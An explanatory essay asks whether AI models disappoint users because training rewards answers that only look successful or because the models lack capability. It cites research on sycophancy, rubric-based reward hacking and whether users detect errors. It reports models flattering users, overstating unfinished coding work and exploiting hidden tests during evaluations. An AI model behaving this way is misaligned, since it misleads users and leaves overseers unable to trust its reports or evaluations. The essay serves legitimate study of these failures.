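# Whether training can check an AI's answers and whether users notice when they are wrong

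## Two explanations for disappointing AI, and the comparison meant to separate them

AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often look better in demonstrations than in actual use. One explanation is that training rewarded answers that looked good, so models learned to produce them whether or not they were actually good. The other is that the models lack the skill, knowledge or context that the work needs. An obvious way to tell these explanations apart is to compare tasks whose answers could be checked during training, such as writing code that either runs or crashes, with tasks whose answers could not, such as giving career advice. However, such comparisons usually count disappointed users, so they miss failures that users don't notice.

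A visitor to a public park with no trash cans left their trash hanging on a tree, then asked a Reddit forum that judges everyday conduct whether this was wrong. The top-voted commenter answered yes, explaining that the park has no cans because it expects people to take their trash home. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the same question with "No", calling the visitor's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. This reply is fluent and kind, but wrong by the forum's standard.

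The question was part of a larger comparison in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026). Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Even in threads where the forum had found the poster at fault, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026). The park visitor got Reddit's answer and not GPT-4o's, so nobody knows how they would have reacted to the flattering one. But the researchers also tested how people respond to such replies in experiments with 2,405 participants. In a regression from the paper's 2025 preprint, flattery raised the rated quality of a response by 0.63 points, from a baseline near 4.9, and the stated likelihood of coming back by 0.82 points, from a baseline near 4.2. Participants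 found flattering and balanced replies equally neutral, as the security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026).

A user in that position closes the window content and doesn't complain. The word "wrong" is debatable here, since a forum's vote doesn't establish the correct answer. This problem is common with personal advice, which is a *fuzzy domain*, a kind of task with no agreed test of correctness that can be applied quickly.

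### The gap between demonstrations and use

Other users do notice when an AI's answers are wrong, though often late. In 2024, Dean Valentine and three friends started a company that uses AI models to search large codebases for security holes, work that companies otherwise pay human testers to do. Valentine's *On Recent AI Model Progress* (2025) reports that when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the company's first months, the switch from GPT-4o alone pushed scores on its early internal tests towards the maximum. Later models, up to March 2025, did better and better on public benchmarks but were almost no more useful to the company. One Claude update brought a minor improvement, the next a smaller one, and OpenAI's reasoning models none. Founders of other start-ups, working on different problems, told him much the same.

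Valentine suspected that laboratories had to some extent trained on the test questions, and that benchmarks resemble school exams more than jobs. He also drew on his own product, whose customers, overworked security engineers, wanted to hear only about holes in live services, ideally ones that an attacker could reach over the internet. The company wrote those limits into its instructions, but almost every public model followed them only sporadically and kept flagging database queries as "dangerous" when no attacker could exploit them. Valentine guessed that developers train models to "sound smart" in a live conversation, and that raising a possible problem sounds smarter than confirming that the code looks fine. The habit is a minor nuisance in a chat window but causes failures in a product that chains many model calls together.

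This is one founder's report, without published scores, on models from early 2025 that developers have since replaced. It also supports the rival explanation about as well. Valentine lists the hard parts of the job as navigating a repository too large for the model to take in at once, inferring what the application should protect, and understanding the code well enough to see where that protection fails. A model that cannot do these things can produce little except near misses. The models' findings were also labeled "potential" problems, which disclosed the doubt.

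Thane Ruthenis had a shorter version of the same experience with Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. In *A Bear Case*, which Simon Willison (2025) quoted that March, Ruthenis recalls that some of the summaries at first seemed dense and intelligent, but most of the content turned out to be "slop". As he got used to the summaries, they stopped giving him that first impression.

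### What each explanation claims

The *performativity hypothesis* is the claim that training taught models to produce outputs that look successful, at the expense of being successful. (The name is used here for convenience and should not be attributed to Valentine or Ruthenis.) The model need not intend this, because training makes whatever scored well more likely to recur. If a hurried judge gives full marks to a report that skips the difficult half of the job without saying so, both the skipping and the silence become more likely, and enough such judgements create a habit that persists after release. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* uses the similar phrase "performative misalignment" for something different, namely models that change their behaviour in safety tests because they are performing for the researchers who test them.

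The rival explanation is a *capability shortfall*, meaning that outputs fail because the model lacks the skill, knowledge or context the task needs. On this view, a weak answer's polish doesn't reveal why it is weak. Language models write fluently about nearly everything, so weak answers are as well written as strong ones even if training never rewarded the mismatch. A model may also confidently report that a failed task succeeded because it lacks the skill to judge its own work. A reader on Redwood Research's blog asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that cannot accurately assess it.

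That reader was commenting on the post that comes closest to a developed statement of the performativity hypothesis, Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Working mainly with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Greenblatt found that the models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He calls this tendency *apparent-success-seeking*, meaning that the model seeks to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives, across many kinds of task. He thinks it comes from a mix of drives and rules of thumb that happened to do well in training, not from a single goal, let alone a plan of sabotage. He puts most of the blame on how developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

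In one example of this behaviour, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to asynchronous operation, which lets a program work on one job while another is waiting. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it answered that it had not.

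That answer bears on the two explanations. A model that can report an omission when asked had the information, so it is hard to attribute the omission to ignorance. But the evidence is not conclusive. Greenblatt also noticed that asking a model to look for issues sometimes hints that there is one, so some such answers may just be agreement with the questioner. He describes the refactoring as a mix of alignment and capability problems, and says he can't fully tell which kind many of his other examples are.

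His evidence is also personal experience from unusual use, on very difficult tasks and often with agents running unsupervised for long stretches. He expects much less of the behaviour he described in ordinary interactive programming. He gave about 70% odds that it would greatly diminish within a year on comparable work, but thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree about the result.

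### How training scores an answer

Both explanations concern what happens when an answer is scored. After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a *grader* scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more frequent. The grader may be a program, a person or another model.

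In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences and then scores far more answers than people could read. This rewards what people tended to like when they read it, which usually overlaps with what is correct, but not always. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites earlier evidence that preference data can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful.

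Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a programmatic check. For a mathematics problem, the check compares the model's result with a known answer. For code, it runs unit tests, which are small programs that execute the code and compare its output with the expected output. The answer's tone and confidence don't affect the check. The check can still be poor if the tests cover only part of what the code has to do, and a grader may reward something unrelated to correctness. In an experiment described on OpenAI's alignment blog, researchers trained a model on invented documents in which RLVR graders reward one style of writing loops in code over another.

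Two properties of a task follow from this, and they are easy to confuse. *Reward verifiability* is how well a grader available during training can tell a correct output from one that only looks correct. *User-side detectability* is how likely a user of the deployed model is to notice that an output failed, within the time that matters to them. The two can differ because the grader may have a reference answer and hidden tests, while the user has only the output and what they already know about the subject, and may have a deadline.

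### The proposed comparison

If performativity is the cause, models should disappoint most in domains where training could not check their work, such as business strategy or personal advice. A grader that can't tell a right answer from one that only looks right rewards both equally, so training pushes models towards right answers only where the grader can tell the difference. If the cause is a capability shortfall, disappointment should depend on the difficulty of the task and the amount of missing context, whether or not training could check the work. A hard problem with a known answer should then go wrong about as often as an equally hard question of strategy.

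Greenblatt's experience appears to fit the performativity prediction, since he found the worst behaviour on work that is hard to check. But the tasks where he saw trouble were also larger and harder than most, and often unlike ordinary software engineering, so a capability shortfall would also predict trouble on them. He reports another problem that fits neither explanation neatly. On conceptual and writing tasks, the models seem to barely try, for reasons he thinks are partly separate from apparent-success-seeking.

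RLVR itself introduces a deeper confound. A model that has practised on many checkable problems should be better at them, so a capability shortfall would also leave it weaker in fuzzy domains, where no such practice was available. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare checkable and uncheckable tasks of similar difficulty, and examine what the failures look like as well as how many there are.

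Even a well-matched comparison needs a measure of disappointment. The usual one, *measured disappointment*, is the share of outputs that users complain about, rate badly or report as failures. This share depends on how often outputs fail and how often users notice. Anyone who uses it to rank domains by failure rate assumes, usually without saying so, that users notice failures equally well in every domain.

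There is good reason to doubt that. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people answer questions on science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, though the researchers count the two as equally persuasive. They had picked questions that people find hard (in a trial run, average accuracy was 47% with two options to choose from), so the result is little evidence about errors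 that any reader would spot. It does suggest that people can use a bad assistant without becoming disappointed in it if they don't find out that its answers were wrong, as often happens with advice.

Ratings have a similar weakness. Naveed and Fain gave one model four sets of instructions and tested how well each version kept to true answers when a simulated user pushed back. The version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, and the version with no special instructions scored 59.6%. People who then worked with these assistants found the accurate one less satisfying and less respectful. But they were discussing policy questions or getting feedback on emails, not asking the factual questions from the accuracy test, so they had few errors to catch and their ratings measured what each assistant was like to work with.

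Whether an error gets noticed depends on the user as well as the task. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found 12 responses that contained factual claims, 9 of which had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong figure or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user was offered several responses and chose the one with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up, and caught it. The sample is tiny, but an expert and a novice could clearly give opposite reports on the same answer.

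These problems also affect the comparison between domains. If users catch most crashes in code but miss most bad strategic advice, they will complain more about code, where training could check the work. The complaint counts will then appear to count against the performativity hypothesis, even if performativity is ruining the advice.

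## What a grader can check during training

Ronny Fernandez summarized the case for the performativity hypothesis when recommending Greenblatt's post to readers of the forum LessWrong. Training can favor one behavior over another only to the extent that the grader can tell their results apart. On hard-to-check tasks, no grader can distinguish success from the appearance of success, so both earn the same reward. Looking successful is easier, so training produces models that aim for it. These models still do good work where checking is easy, but they do much worse where it is hard.

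In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, a model attempts the same task several times. The algorithm then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If a sound answer and one that only looks sound get the same score, the algorithm treats them alike.

Equal scores alone would leave the balance between sound and hollow answers roughly unchanged, so the argument depends on the word "cheaper". It would hold if, for example, "cheaper" meant more likely to earn a reward. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that honest work on a hard problem produces a convincing answer 40 times in 100, and otherwise ends in a visible failure or an admission of defeat. Going straight for a convincing answer works 90 times in 100. A grader that rewards all convincing answers equally would still reward the second approach more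 than twice as often.

Producing an answer that only looks right isn't always easier than producing a right one. When a model can do a task easily, doing it is usually the simplest way to appear to have done it, and when the grader has an answer key, it is almost the only way. Answers that only look right help a model's score most at the edge of its ability, where honest attempts often fail. If the model simply lacked the ability, we would expect failures there too.

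The last step of the argument, from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, is the least secure. A model that has written thousands of tested programs might learn to do the job properly and keep doing so when nobody can check, or it might learn to do whatever passes. Both habits lead to the same output on a perfectly graded task, so by the argument's first step the grader can't reward one over the other. We can only find out by experiment which habit a model carries over to strategy or personal advice.

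Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the term "Potemkin work" for AI labour that looks impressive but has little substance. The essay also notes that models may simply lack practice on hard-to-check work or put little effort into it. One remedy it lists as moderately promising is to rely more on generalisation in hard-to-check domains, which helps only if good habits carry over to them.

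### Checking an answer and finding one

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

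People can make answers easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. Someone who has written the answer key to a mathematics competition can mark many entries quickly, and a programmer who has written thorough tests no longer needs to read each solution line by line. Wei proposes a "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

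Nobody has measured the proportionality Wei proposes, and his main evidence has a selection problem. He points out that AI has solved most popular benchmarks and that nearly all of them are easy to check, but also that benchmarks that are hard to check would struggle to become popular. His list of what makes a task easy to check is more useful for showing that verifiability has several parts and comes in degrees. A claim about a diet is true or false, but finding out which takes too long. A short story takes minutes to read, but readers disagree about it. Career advice takes too long to check, and people also disagree about whether it was good.

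The same task can also be easy to check in one respect and hard in another. Wei says any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working, which is true of what a visitor sees. An engineer needs much longer to check whether the passwords are safe and whether the next programmer will be able to change the code.

### Answer keys and unit tests

The graders in common use differ in what they receive and in which errors get past them.

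| Grader | What goes in | What score comes out | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | The model's final answer and the known one | 1 or 0 | Lucky guesses; bad reasoning that reaches the right result |
| Unit tests | The model's code and a set of tests | Usually pass or fail | Anything no test covers; code that exploits the tests |
| Rubric applied by a model | The answer and a list of weighted criteria | The weighted share of criteria met | Faults missing from the list; criteria the judge credits wrongly |
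| Learned preference model | The question and the answer | A number predicting how much people would like it | Errors that people liked or overlooked |
| Hurried human rater | The answer and a few minutes | A rating, or a choice between answers | Anything that takes longer to check |

Grading against an answer key doesn't reward answers for sounding right, but few tasks have a single known answer. Unit tests can be used more widely, and METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared them with human review. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and they had written tests for the finished code. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted the same tasks without seeing those tests. It passed all of a task's tests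 in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found that a maintainer could merge none of them without substantial extra work. Four had passed every test, but one of these got the core function wrong, all four included too few tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed to do the work from scratch. One task involved a function that cuts text between visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes stays whole. The maintainers' 26 tests for it check what the function returns, but none checks the documentation.

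The sample is tiny, both projects have unusually strict standards, and the reviewers were not the original maintainers. The result also doesn't show why the agent fell short. Training against tests would give it little reason to write good documentation, as the performativity hypothesis requires, but also little practice at writing it. METR saw the agent make decent, if incomplete, progress on these softer requirements. A maintainer would also notice skimpy documentation on opening the submission, so it hardly counts as an attempt to look successful to the people who would use the work.

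In other failures, the model attacks the test itself. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested on the same basic agent software. In one case the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. These exploits took some ingenuity, so cheating doesn't always take less work.

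The cheating made the model's ability very hard to measure. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
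| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, and notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. These were evaluations, not training, but a training program with the same tests and nobody reading the transcripts would have given the exploits full reward. Software with hidden tests is among the easiest practical work to check, yet the estimate still varied more than twentyfold depending on how answers that only looked successful were scored.

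### Rubrics applied by a model

For work without an answer key, developers increasingly have a model mark the answer against a checklist. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe how this works. Each question gets its own list of criteria, each with a weight w. A judge model sets s to 1 for every criterion the answer meets and 0 for the rest, and the reward is the weighted share:

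reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

An answer key is the special case with a single criterion.

One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous. Using the formula correctly and recommending about 150 earn 5 points each, and explaining why the correction should be partial earns 4. Smaller items for the working, the patient's figures and what they signify bring the total to 22, before a small penalty item. An answer that used the formula correctly but recommended all 780, about five times the recommended initial dose, could still earn 10 points. It would score below a correct answer, so training would still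 favor correct answers as long as some of the model's attempts were correct.

A small model trained with such rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench than one trained on a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and marked the HealthBench answers, so some of the medical gain may reflect its biases. The gain was up to 7% on a multiple-choice science exam, which doesn't have this weakness.

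Another team at the same company, Scale AI, tested for that problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with a stronger judge. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria the judge had just begun to credit and measured what share of that new credit a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't climb.

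The wrongly credited answers fell into three groups of similar size. Some met half of a two-part criterion, some left the judge to infer the required point, and some were only on the right topic. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak judge made about seven times as many.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. In medicine, with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it marked by the rubric. When the same panel compared answers without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by about one point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by nearly three. A likely reason is that the rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to including something and only 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out. It is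 easy to list what a good answer should mention but very hard to list every way it could mislead.

This is some of the most direct evidence for the mechanism behind the performativity hypothesis, because the untrained model serves as a control. Its answers were more accurate than those it gave after training, so a lack of skill can't explain the decline. The evidence comes from one small model family, with one training run per setting in the main comparisons, and the judges were themselves models. An independent check on HealthBench found a similar pattern for the weak judge, with scores peaking partway through training and then losing a quarter of the gain.

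Research plans are harder to check, since the real test is to carry them out. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had one model extract research goals and rubrics from published papers. They then trained a second model to write plans, which a frozen copy of that second model marked against the rubrics. Experts in machine learning preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, but preferred them on feasibility in only 36.4%, because the plans had become more complicated. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts, too, were judging how good they looked in writing.

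The researchers used an early version of the trained model because, after about 120 training steps, the copy of the model grading the plans kept raising its marks, but a stronger judge's marks stopped keeping pace. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have fooled the copy. The team had already capped plans at 750 words, since longer plans tend to satisfy more criteria whatever their quality.

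Creative writing shows the same pattern. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one small model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI alignment research, with a much stronger model standing in for a human expert. Training on a weak judge at first raised the expert's scores too, then lowered them within a few hundred steps. Even at the best point, the stories had improved only 8% as much as they did with training directly on the expert's scores, and the research plans 39% as much.

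However, when they repeatedly retrained the weak judge on the expert's full written feedback, they recovered the whole gain with a third as many expert judgements for stories and a tenth as many for plans. So how verifiable rewards are in a fuzzy domain depends partly on how much expert feedback developers pay for. But the expert was a model, and its scores for the same story varied by four or five points out of 100.

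Other researchers are trying to repair rubrics or catch the gaming early. *POLARIS* (2026) adds negative criteria to its rubric for long stories, such as predictability and cliché, found by comparing AI stories with human ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the checklist at each training step, so that the model isn't always trained on the same one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge, so that the researchers can see when a model starts to exploit them. These methods need a standard to compare against, usually a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* states that its stronger judge isn't ground truth, and a developer training the most capable model available may have no stronger judge.

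### Learned preferences and hurried people

The learned preference models used in RLHF have no checklist. Gunjal and colleagues note that they tend to rely on length, formatting and the quirks of the people whose choices they were trained on. Leo Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that training an AI too hard against one of these models eventually lowers the quality of its answers, as measured by a more trustworthy reward model. *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts this result before proposing to fix faulty rubrics ahead of training.

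*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) found that training with a model judge that gives only a pass or fail generally produced better writing than training with a learned preference model. It reports excellence rates between 92.4% and 96.6% on three measures. These rates alone can't rule out gaming, because a model that had learned to please the evaluators would also score highly.

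Human raters come last in this order because they get little time, not because people are poor judges. The experts in the research-plan study had 45 minutes for each comparison, and they still marked a criterion as met if the plan addressed it imperfectly. Ye and Benton used up to about 100,000 graded samples to train on expert scores. At 45 minutes each, grading that many would take one person 75,000 hours, or more than 35 years of full-time work. Developers therefore give raters only a few minutes, train a model to imitate them or, in some cases, use ordinary users' thumbs-up clicks. In a few minutes, a rater can judge tone, clarity and apparent thoroughness, but can't rerun an analysis or follow up a reference. Experiments have shown that training on such ratings can make wrong answers more convincing.

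### How better attempts change what a grader can check

Whether a grader works depends on the attempts as well as the task. One researcher asked 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two programs argue over which digit an image shows, revealing a few pixels at a time to a judge that never sees the rest. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met.

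GPT-3 soon strayed from the task. GPT-4 Turbo filled the hardest parts with placeholder functions. o3 came close but made subtle errors, such as omitting a minus sign, which made the two programs cooperate instead of compete. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards largely succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6. A pass-or-fail check would have shown almost no progress until GPT-5, even though the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5.

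In 2023, even that list would have been little use as a training reward, because the attempts were so far from correct that it could hardly have separated better ones from worse. The poor attempts would have made a checkable task look uncheckable. This is only one task, with a list written by one person, and later models may have seen more discussion of the 2018 paper in their training data. Still, it is a reason to be careful about permanently classifying tasks as checkable or uncheckable.

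Better attempts can also make a grader less reliable. Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 83% of medical criteria. By the end of training, the panel unanimously rejected 65% of the credit the judge was newly giving. The two figures measure different things, but a developer who tested the judge only on the untrained model's answers would have had little warning of this problem.

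## What lets a user notice that an AI was wrong

A developer who doubts a grader can test it against a better one, but users mostly have only the answer. Some notice an error as they read because they know the subject or look something up. The rest find out about it from the consequences, if at all, and they complain only if five things happen in sequence.

Several things have to happen before a user notices and reports an AI's mistake. In an invented example, a chatbot tells a tenant that she can leave her flat with one month's notice, but her contract requires two. The mistake has to have an effect, and it has none if the landlord finds a new tenant at once and lets the matter go. The effect has to reach the person who used the chatbot. If she had asked on her brother's behalf, he would pay the extra month's rent and might never tell her. Whoever gets the bill has to know enough to recognise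 the mistake behind it, since a charge at the end of a tenancy could also be for cleaning. The user then has to blame the chatbot, when she could as easily blame the landlord, or herself for not uploading the contract. Finally, she has to report the failure, for instance by clicking a thumbs-down button or telling a researcher.

The *detection rate*, written q, is the share of real failures that users notice and report. Let p₁ be the chance that an error has an effect, p₂ the chance that the effect reaches the user, and so on, each counted only among the failures that got past the step before. For errors that users miss on reading,

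q = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Because the chances multiply, a moderate loss at each step produces a large loss overall. Users report 77% of these failures if every step succeeds 95% of the time, but only 33% if every step succeeds 80% of the time.

User-side detectability requires people to notice a failure in time to act on it, whether or not they tell anyone. A tenant who discovers the error on moving day is too late to save the rent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways AI agents fail people, has separate entries for failures that people see too late to stop and failures that they can't repair afterwards. According to the paper, repair will probably become harder as agents take more actions on their own.

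### Products that buyers can't judge

Economists have studied the same problem in markets for repairs and medical care. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished *search qualities*, which a buyer can judge before paying, from *experience qualities*, which the buyer can judge only afterwards. His *Advertising as Information* (1974) gives the style of a dress as an example of a search quality and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of an experience quality. Someone who dislikes the tuna can stop buying it, which Nelson considered buyers' main control over such products.

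Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added *credence goods*, such as repairs, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after use. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, points out that if a mechanic replaces brake shoes too early, the new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. A bad outcome also doesn't prove that the expert made a mistake, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even if it was in perfect condition when the dentist last checked it.

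*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that a customer can usually see whether the original problem is still there. He knows something went wrong if his car still won't start, but if it does start, he can't tell whether the mechanic replaced an engine that needed only a small adjustment. Complaints will therefore reveal too little treatment more often than too much. A chatbot that recommends three supplements to someone who needed none will probably get few complaints, because the user feels as well as before.

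Nelson applied his terms to the qualities of a product, and a single AI answer can have qualities of each kind. Someone who asks for a cover letter can judge its tone by reading it. They find out whether it fits the employer's online form when they try to submit it. They will probably never learn whether a different letter would have got them an interview.

The buyer's expertise also matters. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a customer who can make the diagnosis himself may face no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. We would expect this gap if surgeons recommend fewer unnecessary operations to people who could tell they were unnecessary, though doctors may differ from other patients in other ways.

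*Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) names medical and legal advice among the classical credence goods, and people now ask chatbots for both. However, much of the economic theory is about fraud, such as a mechanic who knows which repair a car needs but profits from selling a bigger one. A chatbot may not know the right answer, and it doesn't earn more by recommending surgery. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention that experts may also differ in ability or in effort that nobody can observe, but set these problems aside as less specific to credence goods. For AI, they are the main problems. A model may lack the ability to do a job, or it may skip half of the job and make it look finished, like an expert who hides a lack of effort.

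The theory also assumes evidence that AI users often lack. In every model that Dulleck and Kerschbamer reviewed, someone can verify either which treatment the expert provided or whether it worked. People who follow a chatbot's career advice may see how their career goes, but not how it would have gone without that advice.

Unlike the owner of a broken car, a chatbot user can get a second opinion for almost nothing by asking another chatbot. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models a buyer who can pay to check an expert's recommendation. The buyer gains nothing when checking is prohibitively expensive, and also gains nothing when it is free, because the expert then captures the whole benefit. The second result requires an expert who sets prices for treatments, so it shouldn't apply to someone with a chatbot subscription. But another chatbot may make the same error, and a user who suspects nothing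 has no reason to ask.

### Telling an AI from an expert

Many studies of AI advice test whether people can tell who wrote it. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on HealthTap, an online health platform. Four physicians rated the AI's answers for accuracy. The researchers then picked 30 doctors' answers, 30 highly rated AI answers and 30 low-rated ones. In the first of three experiments, 98 people each read ten answers and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each one.

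Participants were about as accurate as chance at telling doctors' answers from AI answers. They correctly identified the source of 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the accurate AI answers and 50% of the less accurate ones. Their confidence averaged about 3.9 on a five-point scale whether they were right or wrong. An earlier study, *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (2023), also found that ChatGPT's answers to patients were only weakly distinguishable from those of healthcare providers.

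People did better in law, where participants in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) distinguished AI advice from lawyers' advice significantly more often than chance, though far from perfectly. But in two other experiments in the same paper, people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the AI's advice than on the lawyers'. The experiments didn't match the two for length or complexity, so the language may explain some of the preference. Willingness to act also measures how convincing advice is, so the result doesn't show that the AI's advice was better.

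Neither result shows whether people notice errors, because a reader can mistake an AI for a doctor and still see that its advice is dangerous, or recognise a chatbot's style and still believe every word. People who open ChatGPT already know that an AI is answering, so recognising AI text matters more for those who receive it from someone else. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a GPT-3 bot that answered questions on Reddit for a week. Nobody detected it, and readers upvoted its comments as if a person had written them.

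### Telling right answers from wrong ones

For their second experiment, Shekar and colleagues had 96 people judge the answers themselves, again without knowing who had written them.

| Participants' judgements | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Willingness to follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
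| Own understanding of the answer, out of 5 | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

People rated the accurate AI answers slightly above the less accurate ones on every measure, so they may have noticed some difference. But they called 87% of the less accurate answers valid. The differences in willingness to follow the advice weren't statistically significant.

One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air through a tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". This reply sounds careful, and a reader who doesn't know what causes the condition has no reason to doubt it.

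The study counted an answer as "less accurate" even if one physician called it accurate and three answered "maybe", so some of these answers contained no error that any physician was sure of. The physicians may also have been harsh. In a follow-up, doctors who knew which answers came from an AI rated those answers as less accurate than the human ones, while doctors who didn't know found no significant difference. Three of the four original raters were in the group that knew. The participants were only imagining themselves as patients, and the AI was GPT-3, which is long obsolete. The experiment shows that lay readers accept doubtful medical answers about as readily as doctors' answers, but it doesn't measure how often they would accept a plainly wrong one.

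A larger trial let people talk to the AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants chose what care the patient needed, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

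The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which makes it possible to see where correct information got lost.

| Where the researchers looked | Share naming at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model's answer when it received the full scenario | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| The model's messages in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

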